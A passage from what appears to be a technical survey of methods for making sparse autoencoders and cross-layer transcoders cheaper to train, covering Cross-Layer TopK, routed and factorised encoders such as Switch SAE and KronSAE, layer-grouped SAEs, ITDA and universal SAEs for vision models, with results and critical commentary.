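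With JumpReLU, the number of active latents starts high and falls during training, so CLT-Forge begins with dense decoding and switches to sparse decoding once the code is sparse enough. For an activation dimension of 2,048, Draye and colleagues found that dense and sparse decoding took equal time at about 20 active latents for a width of 16,384, 50 for 32,768 and 100 for 65,536. In the last case, dense decoding does about 650 times as much arithmetic in the same time. For sparse decoding, they used PyTorch's `embedding_bag` function, which looks up rows of a table and adds them. In EleutherAI's forward-pass benchmark, this function took more than twice as long as the best kernels. A faster kernel would presumably make sparse decoding worthwhile earlier in training.

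### One budget for all layers

The obvious way to use TopK in a CLT is to keep *k* latents in each layer. But some layers are harder to reconstruct than others, and Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, let the layers compete for a single budget instead. Most of the team works at ByteDance. For latent $i$ in layer $l$, let $z_i^l$ be the encoder's output and $w_i^{l \to l'}$ the vector that the latent writes to layer $l'$. The latent's score for a token is

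$$s_i^l = \max(z_i^l, 0)\,\big\|\,[\,w_i^{l \to l};\; w_i^{l \to l+1};\; \dots;\; w_i^{l \to L}\,]\,\big\|_2 ,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and the semicolons join the vectors into one long vector. The score measures how much the latent would write in total. For each token, the method keeps the $K = Lk$ latents with the highest scores across all layers and sets the rest to zero. The selected latents keep the value $\max(z_i^l, 0)$, so the score affects only which latents are active.

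Lindsey and colleagues had already tried a "global" TopK in 2025 and described its early results as competitive with the per-layer version. Zhuo and colleagues tested it more thoroughly on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has the 36 layers and 4,096 dimensions of the example above. They trained each CLT with 32,768 latents per layer on 3.2 billion tokens of ordinary text, reasoning traces and instruction data. Over the first quarter of training, they steadily lowered *K* from 3,600 to 360, or ten per layer on average. They excluded tokens with extremely large activations from both training and evaluation. Nearly all of these were the first token of a text.

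| Method | Active latents per token | FVU | Dead latents | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.04% | — | 0.578 |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 |

FVU here is averaged over the outputs of the 36 feed-forward blocks. The replacement score, averaged over 100 prompts, is the share of the prompt's influence on the predicted token that passes only through the CLT's latents, not through the parts of the activations that the CLT fails to reconstruct.

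Cross-Layer TopK gave more latents to the middle layers, peaking at 14.4 in layer 16, and fewer than one to the last layer. Compared with TopK in each layer, FVU fell by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points in layers 15 to 19, where it had been above 40%. It rose in each of the last nine layers, by up to 2.2 points, so the average improved by only 0.57 points. A lower FVU also doesn't guarantee a better replacement for the model. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that transcoders for Gemma 3 4B had lower FVU than the model's own strongest neurons followed by a trained linear map, but the neurons gave predictions closer to the original model's. The gain in replacement score, from 0.577 to 0.617, is therefore more persuasive than the gain in FVU, although it comes from only 100 prompts.

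BatchTopK shares its budget across the tokens of a batch as well as the layers. Its FVU during training was 26.98%, slightly better than Cross-Layer TopK's. But an SAE or CLT in use may receive one token at a time, so researchers replace the batch-wide selection with a fixed threshold for each latent. Zhuo and colleagues estimated each threshold from batches in which the latent was active. This made the thresholds too high, especially for rare latents, so fewer latents were active and FVU rose to 29.04%.

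The large gap between Cross-Layer TopK and JumpReLU is harder to interpret. JumpReLU missed its target of 360 active latents, and 41% of its latents were dead. Zhuo and colleagues found it sensitive to the strength of the sparsity penalty. Lindsey and colleagues found that JumpReLU did best of the activation functions they tried for CLTs on GPT-2, but needed more tuning than TopK. Better settings might close some of the gap on Qwen3-8B, but finding them would require training a CLT with 94 billion parameters several times.

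### Where the 2.9-fold speed-up comes from

Zhuo and colleagues timed training steps of 8,192 tokens on 128 GPUs. Their baseline used dense decoding and divided the latents among the GPUs. Each GPU held the complete decoder vectors for its latents.

| Decoder split by | Decoding method | Step | Computation and memory | Communication | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | Dense | 1.025 s | 0.800 s | 0.224 s | 1.0× |
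| Activation dimensions | Dense | 0.552 s | 0.451 s | 0.101 s | 1.9× |
| Activation dimensions | Sparse, in separate operations | 0.436 s | 0.334 s | 0.102 s | 2.4× |
| Activation dimensions | Sparse, in one kernel | 0.355 s | 0.281 s | 0.074 s | 2.9× |

In the baseline, every GPU produces a partial reconstruction for all 36 layers, and the GPUs then add these together, at 147,456 numbers per token. The faster versions still split the encoder by latents, but they split the decoder by activation dimensions. Each GPU receives the complete list of active latents and computes its own dimensions of the reconstruction, so there are no partial reconstructions to add. This layout made the step 1.9 times faster, even though the decoder did the same amount of arithmetic. Sparse decoding in a single kernel made it another 1.6 times faster. At the measured speeds, 3.2 billion tokens would take about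 39 hours instead of 111, ignoring the slower early steps and the time to collect activations.

Communication fell by only two thirds because the GPUs still have to exchange scores to find the overall top *K*. Each GPU sends its 360 highest scores for every token. If all 128 GPUs hold different latents, that makes 46,080 scores per token, about a third as many numbers as the baseline adds up. A limit like the one Gao and colleagues used would shrink this exchange, but could occasionally drop a latent that belonged in the top *K*.

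A fixed *K* makes sparse decoding simpler to implement. The number of active latents per token is known in advance, so the software needs no padding and no rule for when to switch from dense decoding. The number in each layer still varies, and the code falls back to dense decoding for any layer with too many. But the speed-up doesn't require a fixed *K*, since CLT-Forge uses sparse decoding with JumpReLU, and Lindsey and colleagues note that the same layout works with any sparse activation function. Zhuo and colleagues did not time JumpReLU with their layout and kernels, so it is unknown how much of the factor of 2.9 is due to the fixed *K*. It may be very little once JumpReLU's codes are sparse.

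The amount of arithmetic fell much more than the time. If one encoder forward pass over all 36 layers is one unit, a dense step takes 113 units by Zhuo and colleagues' count. The decoder accounts for 111 of them because the auxiliary loss for dead latents requires a second reconstruction. Sparse decoding reduces the decoder's share to about 0.03 units and the total to about 2, roughly a 56-fold reduction. One of the remaining 2 units is the encoder's gradient, which Gao and colleagues' kernels could also make sparse. The encoder's forward pass would then account for about 97% of the arithmetic.

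## Can the encoder avoid checking every latent?

Sparse kernels remove most of the other arithmetic in an SAE, but the encoder still scores every latent to keep a hundred or so. Researchers have tried two ways of computing fewer scores. *Routing* divides the dictionary into parts and uses only some of them for each activation. *Factorisation* computes a smaller set of scores and combines them in pairs to get a value for every latent. Both work at moderate widths with some loss of accuracy, and both rely on assumptions about which features occur together.

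### The Switch SAE

Routing comes from mixture-of-experts language models, where a small network sends each token to a few of many parallel blocks. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the idea to SAEs. Their Switch SAE divides its latents among $N$ smaller TopK SAEs, called *experts*. A *router* gives each expert a probability,

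$$g(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{\text{router}}(x - b_{\text{router}})\big),$$

and the most probable expert, $i$, codes the activation alone:

$$\hat{x} = g_i(x)\, W^{\text{dec}}_i\, \mathrm{TopK}\big(W^{\text{enc}}_i (x - b_{\text{pre}})\big) + b_{\text{pre}} .$$

Choosing the most probable expert is a discrete decision, so it provides no useful gradient. Multiplying the output by $g_i(x)$ lets the reconstruction error train the router.

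Without constraints, the router could send most activations to a few experts and leave the others idle. Training therefore adds a penalty proportional to $N \sum_i f_i P_i$, where $f_i$ is the fraction of the batch that goes to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is that expert's average probability. This expression equals 1 when the experts share the batch evenly and $N$ when the router sends every activation to one expert with probability 1. Results were not very sensitive to the weight of this penalty.

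The encoder now takes $2dm/N$ FLOP per token, plus $2dN$ for the router. In the earlier example with 16.8 million atoms and *d* = 4,096, 64 experts would have 262,144 latents each. An encoder pass would fall from 1.4 × 10¹¹ to about 2.1 × 10⁹ FLOP, and the scores for a batch of 131,072 tokens would shrink from 4.4 TB to 69 GB. The weights, gradients and optimiser state would still take 2.2 TB, because every expert has to be stored and trained.

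### More atoms for the same computation

Mudide and colleagues trained their SAEs on about 820 million tokens, mostly with activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and made two kinds of comparison.

In the first, every SAE used about the same number of FLOPs per activation. The standard SAEs had 24,576 latents, while the Switch SAEs had two, four or eight experts of that size, for up to 196,608 latents. The Switch SAEs reconstructed activations better at every sparsity level and preserved GPT-2's predictions better, and each increase in the number of experts helped. In a separate test with *k* = 32, Switch SAEs often needed only roughly a tenth of the training computation to reach the same error as a TopK SAE, but they used more memory because they had more parameters.

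In the second comparison, every SAE had 24,576 latents, which the Switch SAEs divided among 16 to 128 experts. The Switch SAEs did slightly worse than the TopK SAE, though mostly better than SAEs with a ReLU. Mudide and colleagues put the saving in encoder computation at up to 128-fold, but this leaves out the router. With 128 experts, the encoder computes 128 router scores and 192 latents, or 320 numbers instead of 24,576, a 77-fold saving. At their largest setting of 128 active latents, two thirds of the chosen expert's latents would be active, leaving little sparsity within it.

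How much routing degrades the SAE depends on where in the model the activations come from. The table compares SAEs of equal width with *k* = 64 and eight experts. "Loss recovered" is 1 if the model predicts as well from the reconstruction as from the original activation, and 0 if it does no better than with the activation set to zero.

| Activations | FVU, TopK | FVU, Switch | Loss recovered, TopK | Loss recovered, Switch |
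|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 8, residual stream | 1.1% | 1.3% | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 8, attention output | 15.4% | 19.7% | 0.938 | 0.848 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 8, feed-forward output | 21.8% | 26.7% | 0.868 | 0.801 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, residual stream | 3.9% | 4.5% | 0.991 | 0.989 |

Routing costs little accuracy on the residual stream, where most SAE research takes place. It costs much more on the outputs of individual blocks.

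### Duplicate features

A Switch SAE assumes that all the features of an activation belong in one expert. Many features don't fit this assumption. A feature for plural nouns, for example, can occur with almost any topic, so every expert that handles nouns needs its own copy.

The waste grows with the number of experts. If all $N$ experts need the same $s$ features, they hold $(N-1)s$ redundant copies. With 24,576 latents and 50 such features, 16 experts would waste 750 latents, or 3%, while 128 experts would waste 6,350, or 26%.

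Mudide and colleagues looked for duplicate atoms by comparing each atom with its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. In TopK SAEs, essentially no atom had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In Switch SAEs, 5 to 10% of atoms did, and the share fell as L0 rose. They also found that in a Switch SAE with 16 experts, every pair of experts was more alike than two random blocks of atoms from a TopK SAE, although some experts were clearly more specialised than others.

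Copies also make the results harder to use. A researcher who wants to find everywhere the model represents plural nouns has to identify all the corresponding latents, and missing one means missing the cases that the router sends to that expert. A small change in an activation near the boundary between two experts can also replace every active latent. Mudide and colleagues suggested that duplication might complicate steering a model or tracing its computations, but did not test this. In automated tests, the latents of their Switch SAEs were about as interpretable as those of TopK SAEs.

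### Using several experts at once

If the SAE can use two experts for the same activation, one can handle plurals and the other fruit. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) built Scale SAE this way in *Beyond Redundancy*. The router selects $e$ experts, and the SAE keeps only the *k* largest latent activations across all of them. With 64 experts and $e = 2$, the 2,016 possible pairs can cover many combinations without storing each one separately.

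Scale SAE also changes the encoder weights. If $\bar{W}_i$ is a matrix whose rows all equal the average row of expert $i$'s encoder, the expert uses

$$\hat{W}_i = \bar{W}_i + (1 + \omega)(W_i - \bar{W}_i),$$

where $\omega$ is learned. It always became positive in training, which exaggerates the differences between latents. Ordinary training could reach the same weights without this formula, so any benefit must come from making them easier to find.

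Xu and colleagues tested Scale SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2 with 24,576 latents, of which it computed 768 per activation. With two or more active experts, far fewer atoms had near-duplicates than with one. Activating more than two experts improved reconstruction little further, and with 16 active experts the error rose sharply when *k* was very small. The learned scaling mostly prevented this increase. Some duplication remained. For the word "apples", two latents in the same expert represented Apple, the company.

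At 32 to 128 active latents, Scale SAE's reconstruction error was 37 to 43% lower than the next-best method's. But Xu and colleagues matched the methods by computation, so their dense TopK SAE had only 768 latents, no more than the number of dimensions in GPT-2's activations. The result therefore does not show how much reconstruction accuracy routing loses, which would require comparing Scale SAE with a dense SAE that has 24,576 latents.

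Xu and colleagues' results also conflict with those of Mudide and colleagues. Both groups trained a Switch SAE with 32 experts of 768 latents on the same layer. Mudide and colleagues found it only slightly worse than a dense TopK SAE with 24,576 latents, while Xu and colleagues found it no better than a dense one with 768. Xu and colleagues found that training was unstable whenever only one expert was active, as in a Switch SAE, so their baseline may have been poorly trained. If so, Scale SAE's advantage over a well-trained Switch SAE would be smaller than they reported.

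### Parent latents as routers

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the router, whose choice of expert has no meaning of its own, with ordinary latents. The top level of its hierarchical SAE works like a TopK SAE, and each top-level latent has its own small SAE that runs only when that latent is active. For example, a latent for dogs could have sublatents for corgis and greyhounds.

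Each small SAE projects the activation onto $s$ dimensions, codes it there with a single sublatent, and projects the result back, which takes little compute. The version for Gemma 2 2B (2,304-dimensional activations) had 16,384 top-level latents with 16 sublatents each, $s = 4$ and $k = 32$. The top-level encoder takes about 75 million FLOP per token, and all the work for the 262,144 sublatents adds less than 2% to that. The whole SAE has about 380 million parameters, while a standard SAE with as many atoms would have 1.3 billion.

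Muchane and colleagues trained on a billion activations from layer 20 for four passes. The hierarchical SAEs reconstructed better than TopK SAEs with the same number of top-level latents, and one with 64 sublatents per parent matched a standard SAE that needed four times the computation. Part of the improvement probably comes from a less sparse code, since the hierarchical SAE can activate up to 64 latents (32 parents with one sublatent each) and the standard SAE activates 32.

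The hierarchy also seems to have reduced duplication. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. An average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16 differed between English and French, compared with 9.8 for the standard SAE. The other language pairs showed similar reductions. Absorption was also lower than in the standard SAE.

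The design fails when a feature has more than one parent or can occur without its parent. Muchane and colleagues found a "Bay Area" latent with a sublatent for Stanford. If another latent represents universities, Stanford may need a second copy under it. If a parent narrowly misses the top *k*, the SAE never checks its sublatents, however strongly they match the input. The SAE also allows only one sublatent per parent, so it could miss one of the breeds in a sentence comparing two breeds of dog. *Digging Deeper* (2026) describes a variant that allows several sublatents per parent and gives each small encoder the full input instead of a projection. This takes more computation but no longer confines a parent's sublatents to a few dimensions.

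### KronSAE: two scores for each latent

Factorisation keeps every latent available for every activation. In Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoder of the proposed KronSAE consists of $h$ groups called *heads*. Each head computes $p$ "base" scores $u_1, \dots, u_p$ and $q$ "extension" scores $v_1, \dots, v_q$, all of them ordinary inner products with the activation. Every pair of a base and an extension then gives one latent:

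$$z_{ij} = \begin{cases} \sqrt{u_i v_j} & \text{if } u_i > 0 \text{ and } v_j > 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The function works like a logical AND, because a latent can be active only if both its scores are positive. The square root keeps the latent on the same scale as the scores. TopK then selects the *k* largest latents across all heads.

A head with two bases and three extensions computes six latents from five inner products. If the scores are $u = (4, -1)$ and $v = (1, 9, -2)$, the first base gives latents of $\sqrt{4 \times 1} = 2$, $\sqrt{4 \times 9} = 6$ and 0. The second base's score is negative, so its three latents are all 0.

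The saving is larger in bigger heads. A head computes $p + q$ scores for $pq$ latents, which cuts the number of inner products by a factor of $pq/(p+q)$. With 1,024 heads and $p = q = 8$, the encoder computes 16,384 scores instead of 65,536, a fourfold saving. With $p = q = 4$, the saving is twofold. With $p = 1$, there is no saving, because each head computes one more score than it has latents.

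KronSAE doesn't change the decoder or the memory it needs. Each of the 65,536 latents still has its own atom, which can point in any direction, so KronSAE restricts only the codes.

### Reconstruction and interpretability

Kurochkin and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B. For the reconstruction tests, they trained each SAE on 250 million tokens and tried widths from 16,384 to 65,536, with 8 to 64 active latents. KronSAE could cut the encoder's FLOPs by more than 40% while explained variance dropped by less than 1%, and the gap to TopK narrowed as dictionaries grew. It matched TopK most closely at $p = 1$, a setting that saves no compute. For each $p$, they usually report the best result over several numbers of heads and extensions, which may make KronSAE look slightly better than it is.

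How well KronSAE's factorised encoder performs depends on the activation function. At 32 active latents, KronSAE with TopK explained 81.4% of the variance, compared with 80.9% for a standard TopK SAE. With JumpReLU, KronSAE explained 79.0% and the standard SAE 81.3%.

To test interpretability, Kurochkin and colleagues used 16,384 latents and a billion tokens. The language model Qwen3-14B described each latent from examples, then used the description to predict where the latent would be active. Prediction scores rose with $p$, and from $p = 2$ upwards KronSAE matched or exceeded the standard SAEs. KronSAE also tended to show less absorption on Gemma 2 2B. Its latents respond to a narrower range of tokens, and narrow latents generally score better on such prediction tests, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean that KronSAE's latents match the model's features better.

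The scores that make up a latent are often less interpretable than the latent itself. In one head, a base responded to the suffix "-like", to compass directions and to spiritual concepts. It gave a latent for directions when combined with an extension for regions and directions, and a latent for spirituality when combined with an extension for spiritual concepts and the word "as". But a third combination gave a latent for steroids and hormones, which the descriptions of the base and extension would not predict, so logical AND does not fully explain how the pairs work.

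### When features collide in a head

KronSAE also assumes something about which features occur together. Suppose that two features of an activation correspond to $z_{11}$ and $z_{22}$. Both bases and both extensions must then be positive, so $z_{12}$ and $z_{21}$ are active as well. The formula for the latents implies

$$z_{12}\, z_{21} = z_{11}\, z_{22},$$

so the larger of the two unwanted latents is always at least as large as the smaller of the two wanted ones. With $u = (4, 4)$ and $v = (9, 9)$, for example, all four equal 6. Apart from ties, TopK can't keep both correct latents without keeping at least one wrong one.

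Two features that share a base or an extension don't have this problem. If only the first base is positive, its latents can take any combination of relative strengths. In a good KronSAE, features that often occur together would therefore be in the same row or column of a head, or in different heads.

Kurochkin and colleagues found that correlated features in a standard TopK SAE correspond to latents in the same KronSAE head far more often than chance would predict. They take this as evidence that the heads capture real structure. Their test does not measure how the features are arranged within a head, which determines whether this grouping helps or hurts the codes. Larger heads contain more pairs that can collide, which may be why reconstruction tends to get worse as $p$ and $q$ grow.

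On synthetic data, KronSAE captured the correlations between features better than a TopK SAE when the features came in correlated blocks. It scored between 0.17 and 0.30, compared with 0.12 for the TopK SAE, on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement with the true pattern of correlations. Kurochkin and colleagues describe this as a sanity check, since they built the data to have the kind of structure KronSAE assumes.

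### From fewer multiplications to faster training

The two approaches can be combined. Kurochkin and colleagues built a Switch SAE with eight experts and factorised encoders, and it matched the ordinary Switch SAE in most settings. With 65,536 latents and $p = q = 8$, such an SAE would compute 2,048 scores per activation plus eight for the router, about 32 times fewer than a dense encoder.

Training may speed up by less than the reduction in multiplications suggests, because routing splits each batch among the experts. With 64 experts, a batch of 131,072 tokens gives each about 2,048, enough to reuse its weights many times once they are loaded. With 4,096 experts, each would get about 32, and the GPU would spend more of its time loading weights from memory. Mudide and colleagues reported computation rather than training time, and suggested that the largest gains would come from placing each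 expert on its own GPU. Muchane and colleagues found that their hierarchical SAE trained slightly faster than a standard one with an auxiliary loss for dead latents, but they had not optimised either implementation.

KronSAE's basic implementation computes every latent before selecting the largest, so it saves multiplications but not the memory for the latents' values. An exact shortcut could avoid this, because the largest latent in a head always comes from its largest base and largest extension, and the *k* largest latents overall must lie in the *k* heads with the highest maxima. With 1,024 heads and *k* = 32, the software would need to compute all the latents in only 32 heads, or 2,048 latents instead of 65,536. Even without this shortcut, Kurochkin and colleagues found that KronSAE's training step time grew more slowly with the activation dimension than a standard SAE's.

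The savings would matter most for dictionaries with millions of latents, but the main comparisons went up to about 200,000 for the Switch SAE and 65,536 for KronSAE. Large open releases have had less reason to change the encoder. For example, He et al. (2026) used a standard dense encoder for their SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B. At their greatest width, 65,000 latents, one encoder pass takes only about 8% as much computation as running the model on the same token.

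## Can dictionaries be trained with fewer tokens or shared across layers?

Even with an encoder that needs less compute, researchers still have to train an SAE for every layer, often on billions of tokens. Some have tried sharing a dictionary between layers or models. Others build dictionaries from far fewer activations, or train them only on the kind of text they want to study.

### Why neighbouring layers are alike

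The residual stream is a running sum, so the activations before and after a layer differ only by what that layer added. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, measured this difference as an angle. If $x^i$ and $x^j$ are the activations of one token after layers $i$ and $j$, their angular distance is

$$d(x^i, x^j) = \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos\left(\frac{x^i \cdot x^j}{\|x^i\|_2\,\|x^j\|_2}\right).$$

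A distance of 0 means the same direction and 0.5 means perpendicular. In three Pythia models, the two most similar layers were 0.14 to 0.19 apart on average, or about 25 to 35 degrees. The two most different layers were 0.45 to 0.48 apart, or almost perpendicular.

An encoder scores latents by inner products, so activations that point in similar directions get similar scores. An SAE trained on one layer should therefore work fairly well on the next layer, where activations point in similar directions, and badly on a distant layer.

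### One SAE for several layers

Ghilardi and colleagues train one SAE for each group of similar layers. They begin with every layer in its own group and repeatedly merge two groups, always choosing the merger that keeps the largest distance within the new group as small as possible. To decide when to stop, they average the largest distance $D_g$ within each of the $G$ groups,

$$\mathrm{AMAD}(G) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} D_g ,$$

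and take the smallest number of groups that keeps this average below 0.2. In Pythia-1B, this gave six groups: layers 1–2, 3–5, 6–9, 10–11, 12–13 and 14–15. They left out the last layer because its reconstruction errors followed a different pattern.

A group's SAE has as many latents as a single-layer SAE and trains on the same number of activations, one billion, drawn at random from the group's layers. The SAE for layers 6–9 was therefore trained on only about 250 million activations from each layer. If collecting activations takes compute $A$ and training one SAE takes $T$, grouping $L$ layers into $G$ groups reduces the total from $A + LT$ to $A + GT$.

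The table compares these SAEs with training one smaller SAE per layer, which saves the same amount of computation. "Added loss" is the percentage by which the model's prediction loss rises when a reconstruction replaces one layer's activation.

| Model | Number of SAEs | Computation saved | FVU, grouped | FVU, smaller SAEs | Added loss, grouped | Added loss, smaller SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
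| Pythia-160M | 6 instead of 11 | 42.5% | 10.8% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 9 instead of 23 | 53.3% | 13.8% | 14.6% | 5.9% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 instead of 15 | 53.7% | 18.2% | 18.8% | 6.4% | 8.1% |

Sharing one sparse autoencoder (SAE) across each group of layers raised the fraction of variance unexplained by about 1.5 percentage points and the added loss by about 0.6, compared with training a full-size SAE for every layer. Automated interpretability scores hardly changed, though Ghilardi and colleagues tested only 64 latents per SAE. A single SAE for all the layers saved the most computation but had the worst reconstruction.

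Grouping reduces computation and dictionary storage, but not the number of tokens the model has to process. Features that exist in only one layer of a group are most at risk, because they appear in only some of the training activations and compete for atoms with features from the other layers. Ghilardi and colleagues found that latents were usually most active in one layer and less active in its neighbours, and that latents for a group's first and last layers were the most layer-specific. A feature whose direction changes from layer to layer would need several atoms, or would be represented by one atom that fits none of the layers exactly.

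Ghilardi and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.2 because errors rose faster beyond it in these three models, and they left larger models and other model families to future work. The saving might be smaller on a large model. If groups averaging 2.5 layers, as in Pythia-1B, also worked for Qwen3.5-27B, 26 SAEs could cover its 64 layers. With dense training at the width of 81,920 latents used in *Qwen-Scope*, this would save about 51% of the computation. With sparse kernels, it would save only about 30%, because running the model would then account for half of the original computation.

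### Starting from a trained SAE

Researchers can also keep one SAE per layer but initialise each with the weights of a neighbouring layer's SAE instead of random numbers. Ghilardi and colleagues summarise an earlier paper, by some of the same researchers, which found that SAEs transfer both from earlier to later layers and the reverse. Reconstruction got worse as the layers got further apart, and the decline followed the angular distance.

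This method can save training tokens and computation, but not storage, since every layer still has its own SAE. A short training run might miss features that first appear in the new layer, because the copied dictionary has no atoms for them and latents that were useful in the old layer have to change direction to represent them.

Dictionaries might also be shared between versions of one model. Companies usually turn a base model, trained only to predict text, into a chat model by further training, called fine-tuning. Training new SAEs after every fine-tuning run might cost too much, so *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, a 2024 post by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, tested whether an SAE trained on one version also works on the other. SAEs for the residual stream in the middle layers transferred surprisingly well in both directions.

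*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) evaluates a Gemma Scope SAE trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B. Replacing activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model. The SAE therefore worked about equally well on both versions, but both increases are large.

If an SAE trained on a base model works on the chat model without further training, researchers don't have to collect new activations or train a new dictionary. But the SAE is most likely to miss features that fine-tuning created, which may be the ones researchers most want to find in a chat model. If those features are rare, average reconstruction error could be low even though the SAE misses them.

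### Building a dictionary from selected activations

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, avoid gradient descent altogether. The atoms of an ITDA dictionary are activations that the model actually produced, scaled to length 1. Researchers choose the number of active latents, $L_0$, and an error threshold, $\tau$, and then build the dictionary as follows:

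1. Start with a small dictionary, for example of common activations.
2. Take a new activation $x$ and code it with at most $L_0$ of the current atoms, using matching pursuit, a greedy solver.
3. Compute the squared error of the reconstruction, $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$.
4. If the error is greater than $\tau$, scale $x$ to length 1 and add it to the dictionary. Otherwise, discard it.
5. Remove duplicates, which can arise when a batch contains several similar activations.

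Suppose the dictionary contains only $(1, 0)$, with $L_0 = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$. The activation $(0.6, 0.8)$ is reconstructed as $(0.6, 0)$, with an error of 0.64. This exceeds $\tau$, so the activation becomes the second atom. The next activation, $(0.5, 0.7)$, points in almost the same direction as the new atom and has an error of only 0.0004, so the dictionary doesn't change. A lower threshold gives a larger dictionary, so researchers control the width only indirectly, although they can cut the dictionary to a fixed size afterwards.

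Building an ITDA dictionary for GPT-2 Small took 8 minutes on average, compared with two to eight hours for an SAE on similar hardware. ITDA was therefore 15 to 60 times faster, less than the factor of 100 that Leask and colleagues claim. It reduced data use by a larger factor, reaching its best performance with about 1.2 million tokens, while the SAEs used hundreds of millions.

Leask and colleagues used only one million activations per dictionary, so they could build dictionaries for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 on a consumer GPU. At two bytes a number, a million activations from the larger model take up about 33 GB, compared with 330 TB in the earlier example of a dictionary with 16.8 million atoms. But using the dictionary is slower than using an SAE, because matching pursuit compares the activation with every atom once for each active latent.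 A code with 40 active latents takes about 40 times as many comparisons as one pass through an SAE encoder of the same width.

ITDA also reconstructs activations less accurately than recent SAEs. On two small Pythia models, it generally did better than ReLU SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, it did substantially worse than the available SAEs. If 1.2 million tokens really gave the best performance ITDA can reach, more data would not close the gap. Leask and colleagues don't recommend replacing SAEs where good ones already exist.

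The ITDA paper reports no comparable benchmark results for the Llama models, because collecting enough activations would have cost too much. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it describes three hand-picked latents from a dictionary of 17,939 atoms. One is active on the token "How", another on words expressing surprise, and a third on offers of help with homework. These examples show that ITDA can find some interpretable latents in a very large model, but not how many of the 17,939 are interpretable.

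Every atom is labeled with the text and token that produced it, which gives researchers some idea of its meaning from the start. But the label can mislead. For example, the atom for homework help came from the word "a" in an advertisement for a homework service, and only further examples showed that the topic mattered rather than the word.

This ambiguity arises because an activation usually contains many features. A feature that always occurs with others gets no atom of its own. ITDA allows negative coefficients, so the code could in principle isolate such a feature by subtracting one activation from another, but fewer than one in 100,000 coefficients were large and negative. In one example, Leask and colleagues decomposed the activation of a token in a patent for a camera system. The strongest atoms came from what look like other patents, and a weaker one came from a sentence about gathering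 information on childbirth.

ITDA is likely to miss weak features too, because leaving them out adds too little error to push an activation over the threshold. It may do better than an SAE on strong but rare features, because a single poorly reconstructed activation is enough to create an atom, whereas an SAE needs many examples to learn a feature. But the feature has to appear somewhere in the million or so tokens.

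The labels can also be used to compare models. If two models process the same text, researchers can count how many of the selected tokens their dictionaries have in common, without aligning the activation spaces. Leask and colleagues used this overlap to match each layer of one GPT-2 Small model to the same layer of another that started from different random weights. They succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 69% for centered kernel alignment, a standard measure of similarity between models.

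### One code for several vision models

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trained a single set of latents for three vision models. The models were DinoV2, which learns from unlabelled images, SigLIP, which learns from captioned images, and a standard vision transformer (ViT), which learns from labelled photographs. Each model $i$ has its own encoder and dictionary $D^{(i)}$, but a given latent should represent the same feature in all three.

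In each training step, the method picks one model at random and encodes its activations for a batch of images. All three dictionaries then decode this one code, and training minimises the sum of their errors,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{3} \big\|X^{(j)} - Z^{(i)} D^{(j)}\big\| ,$$

where $X^{(j)}$ contains model $j$'s activations, $Z^{(i)}$ contains the codes computed from model $i$, and the rows of $D^{(j)}$ are atoms. Only the encoder and dictionary of model $i$ change in that step. The encoder has to produce codes that work for the other models too, which pushes the three sets of latents into alignment.

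Training 6,144 latents on last-layer ImageNet activations from the three models took about three days on one GPU. The method uses as many parameters as three separate SAEs of the same width, because it has three encoders and three dictionaries. Each training step also takes more computation than usual, because it decodes three times. The method saves work after training, since researchers have 6,144 latents to interpret instead of 18,432 and don't have to search for matching latents in separate SAEs.

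Sharing the code made reconstruction worse, mostly for SigLIP and the ViT. The shared latents explained 77% of the variance in DinoV2's activations, compared with about 80% for a separate SAE. They explained 61% for SigLIP and 59% for the ViT, compared with about 70% for a separate SAE on each.

Features that only one model represents are at a disadvantage because they help reduce only one of the three errors. Thasarathan and colleagues still found some, including latents for converging perspective lines and tilted views that were active only for DinoV2. Others were active mainly for SigLIP and responded both to an object and to its written name, such as a star and the word "star". But few latents were specific to one model, and more than 1,000 were active about equally often in all three.

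Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the shared dictionaries with those of separate SAEs. Only 23% of the atoms for SigLIP, 26% for DinoV2 and 38% for the ViT had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They conclude that joint training finds features that separate training may miss. This is possible, but they used random vectors as their baseline. Two separate SAEs for the same model can also learn different atoms, so comparing such SAEs would show how much of the difference comes from sharing.

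### Training on one kind of text

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues that an SAE with a fixed number of latents, when trained on general text, learns the most common patterns and has little room for the details of a specialised field. SAEs trained only on medical text learned latents that were more specific and more interpretable than the medical latents in Gemma Scope.

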